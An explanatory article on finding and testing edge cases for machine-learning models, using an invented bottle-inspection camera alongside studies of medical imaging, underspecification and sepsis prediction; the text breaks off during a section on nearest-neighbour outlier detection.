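# Finding edge cases and testing machine-learning models on them: dataset analysis, Monte Carlo simulation and designed experiments

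## What is an edge case, and how does a test built around edge cases work?

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. Developers run a learning algorithm on a large collection of examples, called the training data, each usually labelled with the right answer. The algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until the model's outputs mostly match the labels. A model can match these labels well and still do badly on new inputs, so developers score the finished model on labelled examples they kept out of training, called the held-out test set.

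The training data and the held-out data usually come from one dataset that has been shuffled and split. They are therefore samples from the same distribution, which describes which inputs occur and how often. The held-out score is a fair estimate only of how the model will do on further inputs from that distribution. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), includes this assumption in its glossary, where it defines generalisation as performing well on unseen data from the training distribution.

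Edge-case testing focuses on the inputs for which that average is a poor guide. Its aim is robustness, meaning that the model keeps its performance when inputs vary within the operating conditions, which are the conditions the system should handle. Engineers in driving and aviation call these conditions the operational design domain. In *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) call them the application domain and want developers to write them down before assessing any risk.

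### Where the edges were in ordinary software

Testing edge cases is older than machine learning. Suppose a form field accepts whole numbers from 1 to 100. A tester divides the possible entries into ranges that the program should treat alike (0 and below is too small, 1 to 100 is valid, 101 and above is too large) and tests the values where those ranges meet: 0, 1, 100 and 101. This is called boundary-value analysis, and it works because programmers often set limits off by one. If a programmer writes "less than 100" instead of "at most 100", the program wrongly rejects 100 but handles the other 99 valid entries correctly. Testing 100 always exposes this mistake, whereas a randomly chosen valid entry has a 1% chance of doing so.

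In *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus*, Hamburg and Roman (2025) use the example of a login name that must have at least 6 characters. They list ten ways of getting the comparison wrong. Testing lengths 5 and 6 catches eight of them, and adding lengths 4 and 7 catches the other two.

Testing only at the limits works under two conditions. The inputs must have an order, so that everything between two acceptable values is also acceptable, and a specification must state where the acceptable range ends. Photographs meet neither condition. A grey image of 640 by 480 pixels consists of 307,200 brightness values, each between 0 and 255. There are 2 to the power 307,200 ways to set every pixel to one end of its range, a number with more than 92,000 digits, and practically all of them produce black and white speckle. Averaging two photographs of intact bottles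 pixel by pixel may produce a double exposure rather than a third intact bottle. The content of an image depends on how many mid-range values relate to one another. A crack, for example, is just a thin line of pixels slightly darker than their neighbours.

Hamburg and Roman say that their technique is "not readily applicable" where several inputs jointly determine the behaviour. A trained model poses a further difficulty because nobody wrote its boundaries down. Zhu and Bayley (2021), in *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing*, therefore search the space of inputs for the boundaries, where the model's answer changes from one class to another.

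### Rival definitions

Without a list of edges, people disagree about what "edge case" means, and testers look in different places depending on which definition they use.

EASA defines an edge case as a situation in which one parameter of the operating conditions has a rare value, and a corner case as one in which at least two parameters each have a rare value. A tester can search for such cases with a dataset and a list of parameters, without running any model. This search takes little effort, but the results depend heavily on when and where the data was collected.

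Others define edge cases by extreme values. The survey *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) defines an edge case as one with a single parameter at its limit, such as exceptionally low visibility, and a corner case as a combination of conditions that are each normal, such as moderate rain on a curved road with dense traffic and sudden braking. EASA's corner case instead combines values that are each rare. Testing for the survey's corner cases is a far bigger job, because the tester must combine values from the middle of each distribution as well as the tails. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably, and the simplest convention is to call a corner case an edge case that several unusual conditions produce together.

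In the Fraunhofer catalogue, Poretschkin and colleagues require developers to document that they have searched for "difficult" inputs, meaning data from class boundaries or data so rare that a random sample would probably miss it, although the system should process it correctly. Their example is a ball rolling onto the road from behind a parked vehicle. *Corner case data description and detection* (2021) defines boundary inputs more exactly, as those for which a small change alters the model's answer. The paper also counts every input the model already misclassifies as a corner case, which is sensible because a model can be wrong with great confidence far from any boundary. The catalogue's requirement is loose, since it asks for evidence of effort without specifying how much searching is enough.

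Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving-car safety for about thirty years, uses the definition that differs most from the others. In *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) define an edge case as a situation that unexpectedly triggers a flaw in a system's specification, design or implementation. A tester therefore has to run the system to identify an edge case, and an edge case for one model may be routine for another. A situation also stops being an edge case once the engineers have identified and handled it. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of practical methods for AI safety, similarly defines a corner case as an input that results in unexpected or incorrect behaviour. Koopman's definition implies that an edge case is always specific to the function under test, which Kalisvaart (2021), in *Introducing edge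 cases*, presented to a European workshop as an open question.

Koopman (2026), in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, has since defined edge cases as things that the training data under-represents or lacks. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, also define them by the training distribution. Koopman adds that any mistake by an autonomous vehicle, other than an equipment fault, is by definition such an edge case. That seems too broad, because a model can also err on a well-represented input if the labels were bad or the image lacks the information needed for a right answer.

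### Rare inputs that are easy, ordinary ones that fail

A system can handle a rare situation and fail in an ordinary one. Koopman and colleagues describe an iced-over road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. The combination may be rare, but if the vehicle copes without special design work, they do not count it as an edge case. Their opposite example is a light haze that a human driver would hardly notice but that makes a perception system fail. Koopman also reports that his team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, although such clothing is common in rain and construction zones. The training data had apparently left out both settings.

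Sonntag, Vater and colleagues (2024) encountered the same gap when working from recorded data in *Detecting Edge Cases from Trajectory Datasets Using Deep Learning Based Outlier Detection*. They searched motorway recordings for statistical outliers and then asked experts about the results, partly because a recording can be a strong outlier for a reason irrelevant to testing. A search for rare inputs therefore produces candidates, and running the model on them shows which are failures. The search may miss the haze altogether.

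An edge case is either a rare or extreme input that the system should handle, or an ordinary-looking input on which the model fails.

### An invented bottle camera

The following example and its numbers are invented. A camera on a production line photographs glass bottles, and a model labels each one intact or cracked. The developers trained the model on 40,000 photographs and tested it on 10,000 others from the same weeks. It mislabeled 50 of those, an error rate of 0.5%. The factory has agreed on operating conditions for four factors, which are conditions the tester can vary.

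| Factor (invented) | Operating conditions | Why it could cause errors |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 300 to 1,200 lux | A fine crack loses contrast in dim light |
| Blur | 0 to 6 pixels of smear | Smearing wipes out thin lines |
| Tilt | 0 to 15 degrees | The neck hides part of the shoulder |
| Wetness | 0 to 40% of the glass under droplets | The rim of a droplet resembles a crack |

Some inputs would cause problems for this model without being edge cases. For example, a dead sensor delivers an all-black frame, which is an invalid input. The frame still deserves a test, as 0 and 101 did in the number field, but that test should check that the system rejects it.

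Wrong labels are harder to spot. If a worker labelled a cracked bottle as intact and the model answers "cracked", the test counts a correct answer as an error. The conditions recorded for a photograph can also be wrong. EASA uses the word "inlier" for an erroneous value that falls within the permitted range, such as a Fahrenheit temperature in a Celsius column. A tilt of 1.2 degrees recorded as 12 would be an inlier, and would look just like a useful rare case.

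Other inputs fall outside the operating conditions, such as a bottle lying flat. Poretschkin and colleagues point out that even a fixed machine at a conveyor belt might one day encounter a person on the belt. The system isn't expected to classify such an input sensibly, but it should detect the problem and stop or call someone. Some papers confuse these inputs with ones that are missing from the training data. *A-Eye* (2022), a paper on generating corner cases for driving, places them outside the normal operating parameters, but then explains "outside" as missing from the training data. A dripping bottle at 14 degrees may be an out-of-distribution input, one that is unlikely under the distribution that produced the training data, and still be a bottle the factory needs the camera to judge.

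The 15-degree limit is an example of what Poretschkin and colleagues call the application boundary, the level of disturbance up to which the model should still process an input correctly. The factory should set this limit before testing starts, because lowering it to 10 degrees afterwards would reclassify failures between 10 and 15 degrees as inputs the model was not required to handle.

### Once through the cycle

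The tester first measures the four factors on every training photograph and divides each factor's range into five intervals, which gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 cells. Checking that every cell contains data is the simplest coverage measure that Poretschkin and colleagues suggest for inputs with few dimensions. The average is 64 photographs per cell, but the cells for bottles that are both very wet and strongly tilted are nearly empty.

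Next she lists the factors to test and their ranges, along with an input profile, which is a probability distribution for how often each kind of input should occur in use. This step limits all the later ones, because no test will vary a factor that nobody listed. For the camera, that factor might be green glass from a new supplier. *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020), a post on Koopman's blog, retells a story about a self-driving test vehicle in Australia that misjudged its distance from kangaroos because its software assumed that an animal's feet are on the ground. A billion simulated miles without kangaroos would not have revealed the problem.

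The tester can generate cases by setting up real bottles under chosen conditions or by altering existing photographs with software. She can draw the conditions at random or plan them. For a machine that sorts apples, Poretschkin and colleagues would like every combination of colour, variety and size tested in the real world, and where that is impossible they want a justified selection. For the bottles, taking ten photographs for each of the 625 cells would require 6,250 photographs.

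Each case also needs a correct answer, and the source of that answer is called the test oracle. If the tester blurs an image of a bottle she knows is cracked, the label "cracked" carries over unless the blur is so strong that no inspector could find the crack in the image.

Now she runs the model. Say she tests 200 bottles from the wet and tilted group and 800 from everywhere else, choosing within each group according to the input profile. The model gets 60 of the 200 wrong (30%) and 4 of the 800 (0.5%). The overall figure, 64 in 1,000 or 6.4%, is no estimate of failure in use, because she picked far more wet and tilted bottles than the line produces. If they make up 1% of production, the estimate is

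0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.00795,

or about 0.8%. On a line that fills 20,000 bottles a day that comes to 159 wrong decisions, 60 of them on the 1% of bottles that are wet and tilted.

The last step is to check the test's estimate against actual use. Inspectors re-examine by hand a sample of the bottles the camera has judged, and the factory logs light, blur, tilt and wetness. Suppose 4% of the bottles in the log are both wet and tilted. With the same model and test results, the estimated error rate rises to 1.7%, or 336 wrong decisions a day. The tester adds the new photographs to the data and starts again, although Koopman doubts that fixing cases one at a time helps much when there is a practically endless supply of rare ones.

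## Why can a model pass a held-out test and still fail in use?

The invented bottle camera had an error rate of 0.5% on its held-out photographs. That test was run correctly, but the camera's estimated error rate on the production line was 0.8%, and later 1.7%.

A model can pass a held-out test and still fail in use for several reasons. An average score can hide a group of inputs on which the model always fails. The test set can be too small to contain a rare input. Training and test data can share flaws because they come from the same collection. Training can produce many models that score equally but behave differently on new inputs. Conditions can also change after developers collect their data. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another. For example, a test set ten times larger contains more rare inputs but still has every flaw of the collection it came from.

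### Averages hide small groups

A group of inputs affects a model's accuracy, the share of test inputs it gets right, only in proportion to the group's size. If the group makes up 0.5% of the test set, errors on it can lower accuracy by at most 0.5 percentage points. Suppose 50 of the camera's 10,000 held-out photographs show a crack in the thread under the cap. If the camera passed all 50 cracked bottles as intact and judged everything else correctly, it would score 99.5%, the same as if its 50 errors were spread across all sorts of bottles.

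*Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) criticises held-out testing for giving equal weight to every data point, context and type of error. A missed stop sign counts the same whether or not a pedestrian is in the picture, and mistaking a person for an animal counts the same as mistaking a cat for a dog. Counting errors this way can favour the worse model. Suppose that throwing away an intact bottle costs a factory 10 cents and selling a cracked one costs 500 euros (invented figures). A model that makes 50 errors, all of them false alarms, costs the factory 5 euros, while one that makes 20 errors, half of them missed cracks, costs it 5,001 euros.

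Weighting all errors equally is harder to justify than weighting all data points equally. If the test set follows the input profile, counting every photograph once gives the expected error rate in use, which the factory needs for planning. Rostamzadeh and colleagues want testers to look beyond this average by designing test cases for corner cases and deciding how severe each failure would be where the system will run. They report no experiment of their own, and someone still has to choose the severities, which is much harder when a failure causes an injury or an insult than when it affects a bottle.

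A model can have a high average score and still do worse on some groups of cases, as studies in medical imaging have measured. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use "hidden stratification" for data in which one label covers several distinct groups that nobody has labelled separately. One model they studied detects hip fractures on X-rays. Its sensitivity, the share of real fractures that it finds, was 98.1% on 643 fractures. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, then sorted the fractures by type. Sensitivity was 91.1% on the 81 cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% on the 38 subtle ones. The model missed about 12 fractures in all, about 4 of them subtle, although subtle fractures made up only 6% of the total.

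Scoring each group separately solves this problem when someone knows what the groups are. Medical testers usually group their data by attributes such as age or sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this misses failures caused by image properties that no clinical log records, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that clinically important failures do not always correspond to the information developers have. Some methods search for unnamed groups automatically.

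### Rare inputs and small samples

Thirty-eight fractures are also too few to estimate a miss rate precisely. If a model misses 4 of 38, a 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate runs from about 3% to about 25%. Based on this test, subtle fractures are likely to be harder for this model, but how much harder remains very uncertain.

A rarer kind of input may not appear in the test at all. If it occurs once in 10,000 inputs, each randomly chosen test input has a probability of 0.9999 of being something else. The probability that all 10,000 inputs in a test set are something else is

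(1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.37.

More than a third of such test sets therefore contain no bottle of this kind. The invented production line fills 20,000 bottles a day, so about two such bottles pass the camera each day.

Now suppose that the tester does have n examples and the model gets every one right. This doesn't show that the failure rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate can plausibly be. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the value of p at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

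(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and therefore

p ≈ 2.996/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%, and after 30 it is about 10%. The exact bounds are 2.95% and 9.5%. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a run this long without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time.

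The rule shows that testing rare inputs by random sampling takes many samples. To bring the bound for the once-in-10,000 bottle below about 10%, the tester needs 30 examples without a failure. She would have to go through an average of 300,000 randomly drawn photographs to find 30 such bottles, but only 30 photographs if she can produce the bottles on purpose.

The rule assumes that the test examples are independent and that they resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. Both assumptions can fail. Thirty photographs of one bottle are not independent, so they are much closer to one trial than to thirty. No sample size can guarantee that the examples resemble the inputs in use.

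### Flaws that both halves share

Whatever is wrong with the collection that developers divide into training and test data ends up on both sides of the split.

Duplicates are the simplest case. Suppose the bottle camera took several pictures of some bottles within a second, so that 2,000 of the 10,000 held-out photographs have a near-duplicate in the training data. The model may get all 2,000 right because it was trained on almost identical photographs. Its 50 errors then all fall on the other 8,000, and its error rate on bottles it has never seen is 0.625% instead of 0.5%. The same mistake is easy to make with medical images. One public set of chest X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use has 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, so splitting it randomly by image would put X-rays of the same patient in both the training and test sets. Splitting by patient, or by bottle, avoids this because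 all images of the same one stay together.

Gaps in the data are harder to notice. If the developers took no photographs during the night shift, the test set has no night photographs either, so the score doesn't measure how well the model works at night.

Shortcuts do the most damage, because they raise the held-out score. A shortcut is a feature that accompanies the right answer in the collected data but has nothing to do with why the answer is right. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) note that models often rely on the background of an image in this way. They show theoretically that simple linear classifiers use shortcuts even on tasks that are easy to learn properly. More training on the same data therefore can't be counted on to fix the problem.

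How a model behaves in use depends on how the new data differs from the training data. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) describes two cases using photographs of faces. In one, every face in the training data has black hair, and the model's predictions become less confident for faces with grey hair. In the other, hair colour is correlated with gender in the training data, and the model's predictions reverse when that correlation is reversed in the new data.

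A clear medical example comes from a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition by putting a drain into the chest, and the drain shows up on later X-rays. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues looked through the mistakes of an existing model and found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a drain. Oakden-Rayner then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set as with or without a drain, and the team scored the two groups separately.

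They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The overall AUC was 0.87, close to the published figure for this kind of model, but it was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model therefore scored a patient without the condition above one with a collapsed lung 23% of the time when the collapsed lung had no drain, compared with 6% when it had one.

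A held-out test could not have exposed this, because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set also had a drain, and a model that relies on drains does well on those cases. Patients without a drain are the ones the model would help, since doctors have not treated them yet and the condition can kill. A single radiologist labelled the drains, which is a weakness, although a drain is not hard to see on an X-ray.

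### Equal scores, different models

So far the fault has been in the data. A model can also fail because the data leaves open which model training will produce.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They explain the idea with a standard model of an epidemic. It has two unknown numbers: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the number of days for which they stay infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people I grows according to

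dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) × I.

Early data therefore reveals only the difference β − 1/D. Two made-up cases, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2, both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day and fit the early weeks equally well. But each infected person initially infects β × D others, which is 3 people in the first case and 1.4 in the second. At the peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first case and about 4.5% in the second. Both forecasts would pass a test on further data from the early weeks.

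Large neural networks have millions of such unknown numbers. To find out how much this matters, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model many times, changing only the random seed, a number that sets arbitrary details such as the starting values for training. They checked that the resulting models had nearly the same held-out score, then gave them stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular requirement.

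In their main image experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also trained 30 copies of a larger model called BiT, all starting from the same pretrained version. They stress-tested the models on ImageNet photographs that software had degraded at its strongest setting, and on ObjectNet, a separate set of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual positions and places.

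| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation between copies) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation between copies) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held out | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

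The scores of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on the ordinary held-out test. The held-out score correlated only weakly with scores on degraded images, so it was little help in picking the better copies. A copy that did well on one kind of degradation did not reliably do well on another.

Underspecification explains why copies of a model differ, but the table shows that these differences are small compared with the accuracy that all the copies lose. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points on average, and a favorable seed reduced that loss by only two or three points. Comparing copies still helps with diagnosis. If they all fail in the same way, the cause probably lies in the data or the type of model. If only some fail, the training procedure can already produce a better model, and the developers need a test that identifies it.

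The same thing happened in systems closer to use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies differed more on these pictures than on the ordinary test set. The new-camera set had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the ordinary set, and results vary more on a smaller set. The team tested for this and found it unlikely to be the whole explanation. Their evidence on a skin-disease model is weaker. Accuracy varied between copies for two skin types, and chance could easily explain the variation for one of them.

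One experiment on text used 100 versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge how similar two sentences are. Their scores matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. But the versions differed widely in how strongly they associated occupations with gender, for example by rating "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". The correlation between this tendency and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions.

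A model for predicting kidney injury in hospital patients, built from the records of 703,782 people, depended on the time of day at which staff recorded measurements and on which blood tests they ordered. Staff order extra tests for patients they are worried about, so these details carry information, but another hospital may have different routines. When the researchers shifted the times and removed the less relevant tests, performance fell, and it fell further for some copies of the model than for others. A version trained without the time of day did equally well on the ordinary held-out data.

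A stress test therefore evaluates only one trained model. If the factory retrains the bottle camera next month with the same program and photographs, the earlier result for wet, tilted bottles may not apply to the new model.

### Conditions that change after collection

Even a perfect test set represents only the conditions under which it was collected, and those conditions can change. The mix of inputs may change, as when wet and tilted bottles went from 1% to 4% of production in the invented camera example. The inputs may look different because the factory has bought a new lamp. The right answer can also change, if the factory decides that a scratch it used to tolerate now counts as a crack.

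A model can also perform worse when it is moved to a new place, just as it can over time. The best-documented case may be the sepsis model from Epic, which makes record-keeping software for hospitals. The model is meant to warn staff early of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within days. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version was a formula with fixed coefficients, and independent evaluations found that it performed poorly. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside researchers measured AUCs for it ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

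Epic released a second version in November 2022 and trains it on local data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested this version on 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Performance still varied a good deal between institutions. The model also raised many alerts, and a low proportion were correct.

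A model with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms when the condition is rare. In an invented example, a model catches 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other patients. In a hospital where 2% of 10,000 patients develop sepsis, it raises 160 correct alerts and 980 false ones, so 14% of its alerts are right. If 10% develop sepsis, it raises 800 correct alerts and 900 false ones, so 47% are right. The model distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without it equally well in both hospitals, but nurses in the first would soon learn to ignore its alerts.

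The sepsis studies do not isolate the effect of moving a model between hospitals. Hospitals differ in their patients and in how they define sepsis. Some researchers score the model once per patient, using the highest prediction during the stay, while others score every prediction. Local training may explain the second version's higher AUCs, but Epic changed the type of model at the same time. The figures do show that one hospital's result was a poor guide to another's, and the multicentre study therefore recommends that each institution validate the model on its own patients.

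### Held-out scores as a ranking

Developers often use a held-out score only to choose among models, which is less demanding than predicting the failure rate, and the score has a good record for this purpose. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of well-known image benchmarks by repeating the original collection procedure. Accuracy fell on the new images, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. Later work extended this result to data that differs more from the original. Researchers now call the pattern "accuracy on the line" because, when many models' accuracies on the new data are plotted against their accuracies on the old data, the points lie close to a rising line.

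The stress tests above also fit the pattern, since BiT beat ResNet-50 on the held-out images and on every stress test. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that, on a dataset called Follicles, the model with the best validation score also did best in the final test, although models with similar validation scores differed noticeably there. But the validation score relied on correct labels for the groups affected by a shortcut. When the labels came from an automatic method, choosing a model by its score was hardly better than choosing at random.

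A model's rank also doesn't show how accurate it is. ResNet-50 could keep its rank even as its accuracy fell from 76% on ImageNet to 26% on ObjectNet. Rank therefore doesn't help a factory decide whether to approve a single camera.

The line also doesn't help much in choosing between models that are nearly equal. It appears when researchers compare weak models with strong ones, but a developer at the end of a project is usually comparing candidates less than a point apart. Among the copies of ResNet-50, the rank correlation between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy was only 0.22, with a confidence interval that included zero. D'Amour and colleagues found an even weaker correlation in genetics. They built 1,000 equally plausible models that predict eye pressure from DNA, and the models' ranking on British participants had a correlation of 0.135 with their ranking on participants of other backgrounds.

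Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, asked whether the line is a product of averaging. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which images (or, in one dataset, online comments) from a new source each model got right. They then used an optimisation program to search the new data for a subset where the usual relationship reverses, so that models with higher accuracy on the old data have lower accuracy on the new. To guard against a chance result, they measured the final correlation on models not used in the search.

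Chest X-ray models trained on four collections were tested on a fifth, which had 71,433 images. Across the whole fifth collection, the correlation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the new data was 0.85, consistent with the defence of held-out testing. On a selected subset of 50,000 images it was −0.83, while random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation. Across the datasets studied, the largest subsets with a reversed correlation ranged from 6% to 75% of the new data.

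The relationship can be negative on most of the data and positive on the whole, as two invented models show. On 70% of a new hospital's patients, model A is right 80% of the time and model B 82%. On the other 30%, A is right 90% of the time and B 70%. Overall, A is right 83% of the time and B 78.4%, so A is more accurate on average even though it is two points less accurate for most patients.

In *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article from MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science, the paper's co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi says that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". That claim needs some care, because the paper counts a subset as reversed once the correlation reaches −0.3, which is a fairly loose tendency and does not put the best model in last place. A correlation also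 doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost. The 6% is a set of 250 sketches, and Salaudeen and colleagues caution that such small selections may be uninformative.

The subsets are also hard to recognise without the optimisation. Picking the images that looked least like the training data did not reproduce the reversal. In the chest X-rays, the recorded diagnoses helped only slightly. A label for less common conditions of the lining of the lung applied to 68% of the selected images, compared with 61% of the whole collection.

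## How does statistical analysis of a dataset locate unusual inputs?

Testers can look for edge cases in a dataset before they run the model. They search for inputs that are rare, extreme or unlike the others, because the training data contains few labelled examples like them. *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi, 2026) gives the expected number of labelled examples in a small region of the input space as the size of the dataset times the region's probability. The invented bottle camera has 40,000 training photographs, so a kind of bottle that occurs once in 10,000 photographs has about four labelled examples.

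### One variable at a time

The tester starts by summarising each recorded factor across the training photographs. All the figures here are invented.

| Factor | Operating conditions | Lowest | Median | 99th percentile | Highest | Not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light (lux) | 300 to 1,200 | 390 | 780 | 1,010 | 1,170 | 0 |
| Blur (pixels) | 0 to 6 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Tilt (degrees) | 0 to 15 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 14.8 | 320 |
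| Wetness (% of glass) | 0 to 40 | 0 | 3 | 24 | 39 | 0 |

The 99th percentile is the value that 99% of the photographs fall below. The dataset has no photographs below 390 lux, although the factory wants the camera to work down to 300. Tilts between 9 and 15 degrees make up 40% of the permitted range but only 1% of the data.

The 320 missing tilts may also point to edge cases. Suppose the software measures tilt from the outline of the bottle and records no value when droplets hide the outline. The missing values then mark some of the wettest bottles, and a tester who deletes incomplete rows, as many people do by habit, deletes edge cases. For a factor without an order, such as the shape of the bottle, the tester counts how often each category occurs. If only 12 photographs show a bottle with an embossed logo, the model has very few examples from which to learn the difference between raised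 glass and a crack.

Extreme values can distort the statistics that testers use to find them. For example, a dataset might contain ten tilts of 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 90 degrees, where the last is obviously wrong. A common rule flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. But the 90 itself raises the mean to 10.8 and the standard deviation to 27.8, so it lies only 2.85 standard deviations away. No value in a sample of ten can lie further out, so the rule can never flag anything in a sample of that size. Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2023), in *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data*, avoid the problem by subtracting the median and dividing by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the data. By this measure, the 90 lies 88 interquartile ranges from the median.

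Some variables have heavy tails, meaning that values far from the middle are much more common than a bell curve predicts. Extreme-value methods describe such a tail by fitting a curve to it alone. The tester picks a high threshold, keeps only the values above it and models the excess y, which is how far each value exceeds the threshold:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. As ξ approaches zero, the formula approaches the exponential e^(−y/σ). Statisticians use the formula because the excesses of most common distributions approximately follow it once the threshold is high enough.

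In the bottle data, 400 photographs (1%) have more than 2 pixels of blur. Suppose the best fit is σ = 0.2 and ξ = 0.2. The share of bottles with more than 6 pixels, the limit of the operating conditions, is then

0.01 × (1 + 0.2 × 4/0.2)^(−5) = 0.01 × 5^(−5) = 0.0000032,

or one in 312,500. At 20,000 bottles a day the line produces one about every 16 days, although the blurriest photograph in the dataset has only 4.4 pixels. An exponential tail with the same average excess would predict one in about 120 years.

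Such estimates are sensitive to error in ξ. With 400 excesses, the 95% confidence interval for ξ runs from roughly 0.08 to 0.32. If ξ is 0.1 and the average excess stays the same, the 16 days become four and a half months. The tester can conclude that blur near the limit is worth testing, but she shouldn't rely on the exact rate.

### Unusual combinations

An input can have an ordinary value for every variable and still combine those values in an unusual way. In the invented factory, the light in the hall and the brightness of the image have a correlation of 0.9. The tester standardises both by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A photograph at (−1.5, 1.5) is then a bright image from a dark hall. About 13% of values in a normal distribution lie at least 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, so neither value is unusual on its own.

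The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre of the data after allowing for the correlation ρ:

d² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²)/(1 − ρ²).

A bright image from a bright hall, at (1.5, 1.5), gives

(2.25 − 4.05 + 2.25)/0.19 ≈ 2.4,

while the bright image from the dark hall gives

(2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25)/0.19 = 45.

If both variables follow a normal distribution, the probability of a squared distance of at least d² is e^(−d²/2), which is 31% for d² = 2.4 and about 1.7 in 10 billion for d² = 45. Even one photograph with a squared distance of 45 among 40,000 would therefore suggest that the normal model is wrong there, perhaps because something other than the hall lights lit the bottle.

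For more than two variables, the formula uses all the correlations at once. It still measures every distance from a single centre, which can be a poor reference point. Suppose the factory fills equal numbers of 200 mm and 300 mm bottles. A recorded height of 250 mm equals the mean, so its distance is zero, although the factory has no such bottle. Bouman and colleagues call a point like this "enclosed", because normal data surrounds it.

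### Neighbours, densities, random cuts and clusters

Nearest-neighbour methods compare each input with the ones most like it. The tester scales the variables, computes the distance from each photograph to every other, and records the distance to the k-th nearest, say the fifth. She then ranks the photographs by this distance, largest first. The 250 mm bottle now stands out, because its nearest neighbours are 50 mm away. *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection* (2019) also examines a common variant that averages the distances to all k neighbours.

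When each input is scored by its distance to its kth nearest neighbour, the choice of k matters if strange inputs come in groups. If the dataset has six nearly identical photographs of one odd bottle, each has five close neighbours. The distance to the fifth is small, so all six look ordinary when k is 5, an effect statisticians call masking. Raising k to 6 reveals that they are unusual, because the sixth neighbour is outside the group and much further away.

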